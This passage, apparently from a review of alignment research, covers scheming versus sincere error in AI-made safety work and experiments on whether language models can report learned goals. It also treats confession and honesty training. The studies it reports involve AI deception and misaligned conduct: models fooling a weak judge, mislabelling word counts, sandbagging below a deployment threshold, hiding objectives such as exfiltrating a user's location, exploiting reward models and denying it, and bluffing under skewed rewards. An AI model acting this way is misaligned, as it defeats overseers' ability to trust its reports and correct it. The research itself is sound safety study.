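Wentworth describes several variants. The AI might argue cleverly for ideas that the team already likes. The team might ask it to look for flaws in its own proposal and get arguments that sound good but have subtle holes, because satisfying these researchers is easier than solving the problem. Or someone might examine the AI with good tools and correctly conclude that it is not scheming, which would not show that its proposal works.

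Other variants have little to do with the AI. The company's leaders may want a safety team only for show, or a large organization may implement a simplified, useless version of a good proposal. Wentworth counts these as failures that do not involve scheming, but better methods for finding errors in AI-made research would not prevent them.

Wentworth's ranking is a judgement about likelihoods, and he offers no calculation to support it. He considers 2 to 20 percent a sensible range for the chance that an early system schemes successfully, but gives no comparable figure for slop. Replying to the post, Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of AI control, called it a reasonable account of the field's main limitations, but he still thought stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research was important enough to deserve a substantial share of safety work. About eight months later, Wentworth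 wrote that they had identified their real disagreement but never debated it. He expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, finds Wentworth's account plausible and thinks that language models favour convincing answers over correct ones when the two conflict. When he asked models for new proofs in his own research, he got plausible-looking arguments that assumed their conclusion in one of the steps. With newer models, it took him longer to find the flaw. The models he used are now well out of date. This problem should also be easiest to solve in mathematics because, as he notes, he can ask for a proof that a computer can check, while much of alignment research has no equivalent.

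Demski suggests making models more "coherent", in a broad sense. A coherent model would apply what it has learned consistently across contexts and correct its mistakes instead of rationalizing them. Its understanding of human values would influence tasks such as programming, even when nobody has mentioned ethics. It would also recognize the limits of its knowledge, and so admit ignorance in some cases where it would otherwise make a sincere error. Demski thinks that ideas from logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved claims, might help to build such models, but he describes all of this as conjecture.

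One reader objected that it hardly matters whether an AI answers with a convincing error or with "I don't know", because either way it has failed to solve the problem and people will build the more dangerous system. Demski accepted that his position depends to some extent on "I don't know" being a much better answer. It is better only if developers would slow down on hearing it. The argument of Bowkis and colleagues depends on a similar condition, because even an accurate safety assessment can't prevent a dangerous release if the developer ignores it.

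### How far evaluation can go without scheming

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful. He thinks that flattery or cheating by an AI could leave critical flaws in the case for releasing a system. But he asks only that AI match the best human alignment researchers, so reviewers would be judging work at a level that people already produce.

Reviewers can judge an AI's work by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code. A manager's checks may be good enough to catch innocent bugs but not bugs that the employee has deliberately hidden. If the manager also has good evidence that the employee is not hiding anything, the same checks may be enough. Similarly, a reliable finding that an AI is not scheming makes the job easier for reviewers looking for its sincere errors.

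Evidence about the process behind a piece of work matters most when reviewers cannot judge the work directly. Suppose that people can check an AI's answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They can train it on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how it will do on level 3. A schemer could defeat this method by behaving well at level 2 because people can check its answers there, but an AI that is not manipulating the evidence would not undermine it in this way. Carlsmith thinks that if a model is not scheming, studying its behaviour like this can be extremely powerful, even without much ability to read its internals. Developers could automatically test the model in a huge range of circumstances and look for patterns in how its behaviour changes.

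Goal misgeneralization is a problem for this method. DeepMind's sphere agent could have passed any number of harder levels with more obstacles before anyone paired it with the anti-expert. Similarly, success on level 2 is evidence about level 3 only if the step from level 1 to level 2 changes whatever will matter in the step from level 2 to level 3. But the sphere agent also illustrates why Carlsmith is optimistic, because it openly failed the right test once the researchers had thought of it.

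Carlsmith also argues that some kinds of alignment research are harder to judge than others. Some of it aims to improve a metric, such as how often a model cheats. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad. He worries most about "conceptual" research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as with philosophy or forecasts of the distant future. He proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else.

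Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a case for releasing a system is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors in this step. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI that matches the best human researchers without major advances of the untestable kind, and that people can handle the judgement that remains. Bowkis and colleagues think that errors in this remaining judgement could be enough to make the whole assessment wrong.

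### Whether the errors would come to light in time

Bowkis and colleagues explain that undetected errors are usually tolerable because people build on a mistaken idea, find that something fails to work, and revise the idea. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in it, but physicists gave it up after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. This process of correction is slower and less reliable in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

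They think alignment research cannot rely on it, because the event that exposes an error may be the release of a dangerous system. Carlsmith similarly argues that if an AI's flattery or cheating spoils an attempt to make models more capable, the training run fails and the developers try again, but they may not get another attempt if it spoils the case for a system's safety.

On the opposing view, ordinary errors show up early, in systems too weak to do much damage, and developers fix them then. This is more plausible for sincere failures than for scheming, since a model that is hiding nothing has no reason to behave well until a more powerful version is built. Companies also have a financial incentive to fix these errors. Carlsmith points out that flattery and cheating interfere with programming, business planning and many other tasks that companies want to automate. The same faults should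 slow the development of more capable AI, and a remedy that worked in biology or computer science might also work for alignment.

He also rejects the idea that people must create a dangerous situation to learn anything about it. Before handing a friend a knife, someone can be confident that the friend will not stab them. Past behaviour is a poor guide only if the new situation differs in a way that matters, and a critic has to explain what the difference is.

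Commercial incentives are an incomplete safeguard because they work best on errors with quick consequences. Demski watched a software developer try an AI tool that builds whole applications. After a few simple examples the developer said it was like magic, but over the next few hours he became steadily less impressed. Demski thinks the tool had been tuned to do well on the examples that people try first. He expects later tools to keep impressing people for days or weeks, and eventually for months or years, without having solved the underlying problem. If he is right, errors that show up quickly would disappear first, and those that take longer to show up would remain.

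One objection is that an AI with bad ideas about safety should also have bad ideas about building better AI, and so should never produce a dangerous successor. Demski replies that developers can quickly test whether a proposed improvement works in the short term. They would throw out the failures and keep the proposals that seemed to work, including any that would cause trouble later.

Trying to fix an error can also hide it. If developers keep changing a model until their test no longer finds a problem, they may have only taught it to pass the test. Carlsmith agrees that this is a risk but does not think it inevitable. Training a model directly on a test puts much more pressure on it to pass than using the test only to check the finished model does.

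Errors that annoy customers or waste a company's money therefore seem likely to be corrected early. If the research assistant's chatbot kept claiming to have run checks it had skipped, people who used it for long assignments would eventually complain. Early correction seems much less likely for a mistaken belief that evidence from weaker systems also applies to a stronger one, because that belief may cause no trouble until the stronger system is in use. Even then, one wrong assessment need not be catastrophic. The system might be safe anyway, or its developer might release it gradually and notice a problem in time to withdraw it. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that the result could be catastrophic.

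### Whether a capable researcher would know that its work was poor

Another objection is that an AI that can do good alignment research ought to recognize bad alignment research, including its own. A human expert paid by the word for reports that nobody read might write bad ones, but would know they were bad. And to produce arguments that appeal to a particular group of reviewers, an AI would seem to need to think about the reviewers as well as the problem. On this view, most bad work by capable AI would be done knowingly, and methods for detecting dishonesty would catch much of it.

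The reply is that a system can be capable of good work without comparing everything it writes with that standard. For example, a language model trained only to predict text might continue an excellent paper at the same level. If it were given the opening of a mediocre paper, it would not use that ability. It would predict what a mediocre author would write next, and nothing in that task requires it to work out what a better author would have written.

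An AI can also please its reviewers without thinking about them. If training rewards arguments that reviewers accept, the model can develop habits that persuade those reviewers, whether or not it ever represents why they work. The loan-summarizing model may have acquired its harsher language this way. An AI might even be able to describe the danger of plausible but wrong research and still do nothing to avoid producing it, because training never rewarded the AI for avoiding it.

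Researchers could investigate a case by giving the finished work to a fresh copy of the model and asking in neutral terms what flaws the work has. If the copy finds the error, the model was able to recognize it. That would not prove that the first copy knew about the error while writing, since people also miss mistakes in their own drafts that they would notice in a colleague's. The research assistant might likewise criticize another researcher for testing honesty with short factual questions but miss the same flaw in its own report. If the copy finds nothing, the model may be unable to see the flaw, or the neutral request may have failed to bring out what it knows.

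## Experiments on whether models can report the goals they have learned

Asking an honest model about its goals helps an auditor only if the model can describe what it learned in training. Researchers can test this by training a model to follow a rule without ever stating the rule, then asking the model to state it.

### Choosing before explaining

Atkinson and colleagues did this with the model that learned to choose products for 100 fictitious characters. For each character they drew the five hidden weights at random and scaled them so that the strongest was 100 or −100. A character named Gregor Samsa might strongly dislike noisy washing machines and care only a little about their price. The value of an option to a character was

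U = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where pᵢ is the character's weight on attribute i, xᵢ is the option's figure for that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the attribute's range. The model saw two options at a time and learned to pick the one with the higher value. Common sense was no guide, because a random weight could just as easily make a character prefer the noisier machine.

The researchers estimated the weights the model had learned by calculating which ones best explained 16 of its choices for each character. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute and averaged 24 answers. The model could not see its earlier choices, so it could not answer by looking for a pattern in them.

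A copy of the model saved partway through training, checkpoint 1000, already made choices that followed the hidden weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched those choices (0.25). By checkpoint 3000, the reports had largely caught up. An auditor who questioned the earlier copy would have learned little about the preferences it was already following quite reliably.

This model had 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers also trained four smaller models from the same family, Qwen3, the smallest with 0.6 billion. All five learned to choose about equally well, but only the largest began to describe its new preferences. Before this training, every model except the smallest had described its choices better than chance, probably because its choices and descriptions both followed common sense. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the descriptions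 ended up negatively correlated with the choices, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

Two further checks make the result harder to generalize. In Gemma-4, a family of models from Google, reports did not lag behind choices and then catch up. In some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model, the two improved together. In others, the model learned to choose well but its reports stayed poor, so the inability to report may not be temporary. In the other check, the large Qwen3 model could write out its reasoning before it answered, and its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, with no early collapse. The model may have imagined a few choices and worked out what they had in common, but the researchers did not test this. The check also covered only one training run.

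### Where a model stores a preference

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Atkinson and colleagues suspected that a preference had to be in the right layers before the model could talk about it. They had trained an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged. When they removed the adapter from one layer after another, the copy from checkpoint 3000 responded five or six layers earlier than the copy from checkpoint 1000. They hypothesize that a model already has some machinery for putting what it knows into words, and that a preference stored in later layers can still affect a choice but arrives too late for that machinery to use.

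To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of the 40-layer, 14-billion-parameter model, which could not describe its preferences after ordinary training. Its reports became markedly more accurate, and it still chose well. Training only the later layers never had this effect, so training fewer weights does not by itself explain the improvement.

If the hypothesis is right, a model that describes itself accurately should use much the same computation to make its choices and to describe them. The researchers trained 32 pairs of adapters, each pair on one new character. One adapter in each pair sat on top of checkpoint 1000 and the other on top of checkpoint 3000. Both chose well, but only the adapter on checkpoint 3000 described its choices accurately. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every component contributed to choosing and to describing. They then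 compared the two patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the patterns match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. Layer 38 mattered most for reporting in both groups. It also mattered most for choosing in the accurate reporters, but in the inaccurate ones layer 49 did. The researchers checked the estimates by switching off all but the components that mattered most for one task and running the other task. Recovering a given share of an adapter's effect took one-twelfth to one-eighth as many components in the accurate reporters as in the inaccurate ones.

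This test could be useful because it does not require anyone to understand the report or know the right answer. Researchers cannot yet use it to judge a single model, because the two groups' scores overlap and a low score is weak evidence that a report is wrong. Among the 100 characters in the checkpoint 1000 model, the score correlated with accuracy at only about 0.2. Real goals are also unlikely to consist of five numbers.

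### Models that could describe what they had learned

Other experiments had more favourable results. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that models could describe behaviours they had learned only from examples in training. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to take gambles, such as choosing an even chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. When asked questions like whether it preferred risk or safety, the model correctly described itself as risk-seeking in every answer. In a second experiment, a model learned to write insecure code, and it acknowledged this in 82 to 85 percent of its answers.

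The behavior learned in the third experiment is the most like a goal. A model learned to steer a conversation until the user said a particular word, such as "ring", without saying the word or revealing what it was doing. When the researchers asked which word it was trying to get the user to say, between 56 and 72 percent of its answers were correct, depending on the word and the training method.

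These behaviours are much easier to describe than the preferences of 100 characters, since one word is enough for each. They may also be easy because the model can describe them without using any record of its own behaviour. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the self-description by adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations, whatever the model was doing. A constant push towards risk could change both which gamble the model takes and which word it picks when asked about risk. An auditor would get the right answer whether or not the model used a record of its behaviour, but might not get it for a goal that affects behaviour only in certain situations.

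*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites earlier work in which models were much worse at describing a behaviour when it appeared only after a narrow trigger. A misgeneralized goal may be similarly hard to report, because it produces unusual behaviour only when circumstances change.

The wording of the question can also matter. One model in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* had learned to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its recipes, but could hardly list them when asked what it had to avoid. When the researcher instead named a dish and asked which ingredients it would personally use, its answers matched its later choices 87.8 percent of the time. Guesses based on how often it avoided each ingredient would have matched 77.4 percent of the time.

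That gap is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. Listing the ingredients for a dish is close to writing the recipe, so the model may have been repeating the behaviour rather than describing it. The figures are also hard to reconcile. In this part of the study the model left garlic out of only 19 percent of dishes, yet the trained models supposedly avoided all five ingredients about 90 percent of the time. The finding that the model could not name what it avoided is firmer, because it held even when the researcher added 20 examples of the correct self-description to the training data.

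### Whether the answer is about the model itself

A model can describe itself correctly without self-knowledge if its description fits most AI assistants. For example, its claim that it sometimes gives in when users push back may be true simply because most assistants do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking models about themselves and about AI agents in general.

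Researchers measured the behaviour of 12 models on nine evaluations. One evaluation recorded, for each exam subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The models then predicted their own rates, and the researchers calculated how well the predictions matched the pattern across subjects or situations. When the models were given a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Asking them instead about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour at least as well, at 0.28, and averaging the other models' predictions about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35.

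Asking models about themselves rather than a generic agent mainly made their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rates to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

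This result does not necessarily contradict that of Betley and colleagues, because the two tasks differ. Blandfort and Pawar asked for the pattern of a behaviour across many situations, and a model could know that it often gives in without knowing on which subjects. They also tested tendencies that models had acquired in ordinary development, whereas Betley and colleagues tested unusual ones they had just trained in. A misgeneralized goal would usually arise in ordinary development too, so in that respect Blandfort and Pawar's discouraging result is more relevant.

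Some models confess to things that are not true. Cooney and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that researchers have often used to build model organisms. They asked the unmodified model 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and related behaviour. It gave four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective and that it had been trained to conceal its motivations. It gave three more on 11 questions about deliberately doing badly on tests. Three other open models gave none on those 11.

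The researchers also asked about four specific traits that nobody had trained into the model, such as making up citations. Llama gave false confessions on 17.5 to 20 percent of these questions, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent for two newer Qwen models. This difference affects how much an auditor can trust a confession. Suppose one model in ten has a certain trait and always admits it. If the other nine falsely confess 20 percent of the time, only about 36 percent of confessions are true, compared with about 82 percent if they falsely confess 2.5 percent of the time.

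Cooney and colleagues asked similar questions of a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model said that it had a hidden objective but denied having a secret one. It also falsely denied having learned to exploit reward models, and falsely claimed a secret objective to take over the world. Its training had included hiding its real objective, so some of the denials may be lies, but concealment does not explain the claim about taking over the world. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the model may be unable to introspect on its objective. If so, a lie detector that found no lie in its denials could be working correctly.

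Llama 3.3 70B is an old model, so its false confessions are weak evidence about current models. They do affect how earlier research should be interpreted, since many tests of lie detection and auditing used Llama 3.3 70B.

### Training a model to describe itself

If a model contains information about what it has learned but does not use it in its answers, training might teach it to do so. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, created nearly 700 variants of a model, each with a known behaviour. For example, one played down fire risks and another always chose the cheapest home. The researchers then trained a single adapter on many of these variants at once, so that each variant would describe its own behaviour when asked. A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. The researchers could attach the finished adapter to other models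 built from the same original, usually Llama 3.3 70B.

The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models in AuditBench, which have hidden behaviours and additional training to deny them. An AI agent investigating the models found the hidden behaviour 59 percent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next best tool.

They also attached it to the version of Llama that exploits reward models, which had learned 52 behaviours that serve that one objective. With the adapter, the model admitted to 16 of them, up from 2 without it. But it never stated the objective itself, possibly because the researchers had trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model. Even so, this is the most important result for misgeneralized goals. With such an adapter, the fictional research assistant might report that it tests chatbots on short questions and picks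 the training method with the better score, but the auditor would still have to work out that it was pursuing the score.

The adapter was less effective on behaviours that a model already had before the researchers built variants from it. It correctly described two such behaviours 8 and 10 percent of the time, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the researchers introduced the same behaviours afterwards. A developer looking for a goal that its model acquired in ordinary training would face the first, harder case.

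The adapter also causes models to report behaviours they do not have, as Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge. Kutsyk and Zieliński measured how often this happens with eight versions of a Qwen model, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. They asked each version 100 questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the hidden behaviour. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into its English answers, and on none for a model that switched entirely to French. For the second model, at least 99 percent of the answers confidently described a behaviour it did not have.

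Kutsyk and Zieliński instead trained a separate adapter for each model, using the data that had given the model its behaviour. These adapters had an average success rate of 66 percent, compared with 39 percent for the general adapter, and 29 percent of their answers contained invented behaviours, down from 59 percent.

With the adapter, models sometimes reported tendencies that went beyond the behavior in their training data. One model, trained only to give wrong answers to trivia questions, had developed a wider tendency to say false things, and it reported that tendency. A method that did this dependably could help with goal misgeneralization, where the training data fits both the intended goal and the wrong one. The adapter is not yet dependable. An automated judge classified many of its reports as describing a general tendency, but independent raters agreed with only about 30 percent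 of those classifications.

### When a model does not know that it has a goal

These experiments make it more plausible that the research assistant could pursue a benchmark score while sincerely saying that it was trying to make chatbots honest. Kutsyk and Zieliński suggest that the false answer would probably be reassuring because developers train models extensively to present themselves as helpful and harmless, and a model asked about itself tends to fall back on that description.

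The experiments also suggest that this ignorance is often only partial. In Atkinson and colleagues' study, more training, written reasoning and storage in earlier layers were each associated with better reports. Shenoy and colleagues more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions in one model by adding a fixed set of numbers at a single layer, which suggests that the model already contained much of the information. A model that cannot state its goal when asked directly may therefore still contain the information an auditor needs. It may be worth asking in several ways, such as having the assistant choose between two specific training methods instead of asking about its aims.

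These experiments don't show how often a model would be unable to report a misgeneralized goal. The researchers knew what most of these models had learned because they had put it there. Nobody could check the research assistant's description of its goal in the same way, so a denial or confession from it would be weak evidence unless its behaviour supported it.

### Recognizing a behaviour as harmful

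Reporting a behaviour is different from recognizing it as flawed. Atkinson and colleagues' model could report that a character preferred noisy washing machines, but that preference was not a flaw. The introspection adapters taught models to describe their behaviour but not to judge it. Bozoukov and colleagues came slightly closer to testing recognition by asking a model whether its code was secure, though it could answer correctly without seeing insecure code as a fault.

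In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked models to judge themselves. They used *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model harmful in many unrelated ways. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Then they trained the same models again on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

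At each stage, they measured harm with 320 prompts designed to provoke replies such as insults, stereotypes and dangerous advice, and counted the worst of ten replies to each. They also had the models rate themselves on six pairs of traits, including good or evil and harmless or harmful. Some questions required a number or a choice between two words. Others were indirect, requiring the model to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was good and in another if it was evil.

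On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst, the average self-rating over all six pairs was 0.04 for the original models, 0.53 after the harmful training and 0.19 after the corrective training. Across all 15 models, self-ratings and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. The averages for harmfulness alone were as follows.

| Training | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
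| Wrong trivia answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The trivia models' scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because these models had learned to answer questions wrongly. A model that still considered itself good might call itself evil simply because that was the wrong answer. This does not explain why self-ratings also rose in the models trained on insecure code.

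The second row shows an error that should worry auditors. After the corrective training, the largest trivia model was nearly back to normal, with a measured harm of 0.18, so the two smaller ones must have averaged about 0.55, not far below their level before the training. Yet the trivia models now rated themselves as almost harmless. The training had changed their self-ratings much more than it had changed the smaller models' behavior.

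Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, give another reason for caution. They asked emergently misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. The models' ability to tell their own writing from another model's also generally fell to about chance. Tagade and colleagues think this kind of training breaks up a model's usual character rather than giving it a coherent bad one. If so, a high self-rating for harm might partly reflect confusion. But a confused model could still be right that something was wrong with it, and GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code usually still identified itself correctly.

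The harm in these experiments was also easy to recognize. Insults and dangerous advice are bad by standards that appear often in a model's training data. The research assistant's goal looks good by the same standards, since raising a score for honesty sounds like what its developers asked for. To see the flaw, the assistant would have to compare its goal with what its developers actually wanted. The closest test of this ability was asking GPT-4.1 whether it was "aligned" or "misaligned", but none of these studies asked that of a model whose flaw looked like good work. A model that cannot make the comparison would not find a fault to report, even if its developers had trained it to admit its faults.

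## Experiments with honesty training

When a model is sincerely wrong, it already reports what it believes, so honesty training has nothing to correct. Accuracy training could correct the error because it is meant to make the model's beliefs true.

Honesty and accuracy do not necessarily improve together. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which scores them separately, found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. It also criticizes many earlier honesty tests for measuring accuracy instead.

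### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers the user, and its answer receives a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A system message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps the reward it got by cheating.

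In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to guarantee. It then labelled each sentence with its required word count, putting "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

The researchers trained a model on tasks like this with a judge that was poor at counting. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate even though the same judge scored them. By the end of training, it confessed nearly every time it had broken the instruction.

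In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this might happen. Suppose a genuine attempt at a programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 percent chance. The trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick might also fool the judge half the time. But admitting it is easy, since the model can point to what it did. If the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time, admitting earns more than denying. This reasoning assumes that the model knows about the trick, because a model that has made a sincere mistake has nothing to point to.

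### Missed confessions

Across OpenAI's tests, all designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. This figure appears to be a share of all responses rather than of violations. If the model had misbehaved in half of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8 percent of its violations.

With a newer version of the training, Barak and colleagues found that confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one for *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. In that test, the model was warned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay under the limit.

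OpenAI also examined why confessions failed. Almost all the failures happened when the model was "genuinely confused", either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it did not realize it had made a mistake. OpenAI's summary does not separate these two causes, so it does not show how often the model believed a wrong answer.

The finding is good news about concealment, but it also means that the failures remaining after confession training were mostly sincere. The 4.4 percent figure would not apply to work with a different mix of known and unknown flaws. Suppose a model confesses 95 percent of the flaws it knows about and 10 percent of the others. In a test with 90 known flaws and 10 unknown ones, it would fail to confess 13 or 14. In the earlier example of 100 flawed reports, where the model knew about only 20 of the flaws, it would fail to confess 73.

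A model might confess to some flaws it had not known about, because writing the confession makes it look at its answer again. Before training, the model in Barak and colleagues' tests often wrote that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. After training, it more often said that it had, and named the instruction it broke. This change could reflect greater honesty or more careful checking. For example, a model that recounts the words in a sentence can find an honest miscount as well as a deliberately false label.

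More careful checking has limits when nobody supplies the right answers. The judge that scores confessions is not told whether the model complied. OpenAI points out that if trainers knew this, they could simply penalize the violation. The judge instead rewards an account backed by evidence, so it cannot correct an error that neither it nor the model can detect.

A misgeneralized goal creates a further problem because the model itself writes the list of objectives. The research assistant might list "raise the honesty score" and truthfully report success. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions may miss "unknown-unknowns", because a model can answer all its developers' questions honestly and still not mention what they never thought to ask about.

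### Admitting a hidden objective

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler method called self-report fine-tuning. They took 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each. In one, GPT-4.1 answered correctly and confirmed its answer when asked. In the other, it answered incorrectly and then admitted that the answer was false. They trained the model on these 770 conversations, then tested it on four long tasks whose instructions gave it a second objective to keep secret. One of these objectives was to book flights only on American Airlines, although its flights cost far more. Another was to send the user's location to an outside email address.

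The researchers then asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its answers with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of admissions that were true and R (recall) is the share of cases with a hidden objective in which the model admitted it. The trained model averaged 0.98. The original model scored 0 because it denied having an objective every time. The trained model also revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

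Admitting mistakes about school subjects had therefore carried over to a very different situation. But the model did not have to discover its objective, which was written in its instructions, and it confessed to objectives even when it had failed to carry them out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not extend to goals acquired in training, which a model may be unable to describe. Their training also made the model less likely to follow system instructions in general, and compliance on a separate test fell from 72 to 61 percent. Since confessing meant disobeying the order to keep quiet, this lower compliance probably explains some of the improvement, though Li and colleagues doubt it was the main cause.

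Another experiment separated honesty from accuracy. Li and colleagues chose difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, so it probably believed that answer. They trained one copy of the model to say that the wrong answer was false, which was accurate but contradicted its belief, and another to say that the wrong answer was true, which was honest but inaccurate. Training on the accurate statements mostly eliminated the effect on hidden objectives, while training on the honest ones restored much of it. Correcting a model's sincere errors in this way may therefore teach it to contradict its beliefs, which could weaken the honesty that the training is meant to produce.

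In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested honesty training in five settings where models said things they apparently knew to be false. Most of the evidence that the models knew this came from asking them again without the pressure to lie. The training data covered unrelated subjects, so a model could not have improved by learning the right answers. Training raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 percent, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 percent.

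Progress was smallest in the setting most like a misgeneralized goal. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned in training to exploit flaws in reward models and to deny doing so. Honesty training brought its honesty rate to 36 percent, compared with 10 percent for prompting alone. Wang and colleagues are unsure how well the model knows its own goal, and therefore what the highest possible score is, since some of the remaining denials may be sincere.

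Marks, Nanda and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen protests. The models often state falsehoods about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they know the facts. This setting is more natural than one with dishonesty created for research, but it still excludes sincere errors, because the researchers relied on the occasional correct answers to identify the falsehoods as dishonest.

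### Rewards that change what a model reports

Ordinary training can separate a model's reports from its beliefs without anyone intending it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, rewarded models for judging whether programs were correct. Calling a program correct always earned b, because the reward did not check that verdict. Calling it buggy earned r, but only if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, reporting a bug earns pr on average, so it pays better than bluffing only when

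pr > b.

For example, with b = 1 and p = 0.7, r must exceed about 1.43. When pr was well below b, models learned to bluff. On a similar task with logic problems, a probe trained before the reinforcement learning could still read the truth from the model's activations after the model's honest answers had collapsed.

Rewarding bug reports too much caused the opposite error. When pr was three times b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Developers who reward admissions too generously might similarly get false confessions.

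Training can also make it hard to interpret a model's silence about its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, starting each time from a version that could already admit failure and rewarding only correct solutions. The finished models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. Ten runs continued from the same halfway point produced models that admitted between 11 and 88 percent of their failures.

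The models' ignorance of their errors probably does not explain much of this variation. When the researchers inserted a message stating that a checker had found the answer wrong, the models did not admit the error more consistently. Supplying the opening words of an admission had a larger effect. Feng and colleagues could not tell whether a silent model had recognized its error. Smaller experiments with other model families did not show the same large spread.

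### Training more accurate beliefs

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied errors that a model has the knowledge to correct. A model asked for a politician born in New York City might answer Hillary Clinton, even though it gives her birthplace correctly in a separate conversation. The researchers collected such errors and let three small open models continue writing after the wrong answer. The models took back at most 26 percent of these answers.

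A probe suggested that the models believed their wrong answers when they gave them, despite knowing better in another context, and so were not concealing the truth as they appeared to be. The researchers trained the probe on true and false answers from other datasets and read it just after the model answered. It could not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted well which answers the model would take back. Pushing the model's activations towards disbelief made it take back more than 70 percent of its answers, right and wrong alike, while pushing them towards belief made it take back almost none.

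Yang and Jia then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to confirm its right answers and reject its wrong ones. On questions like the one about politicians, the model rejected 85 percent of its wrong answers after training, up from 26 percent, but the share of its rejections that were justified fell from 90 to 78 percent. The probe also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the training made the model's beliefs, as well as its statements, more accurate.

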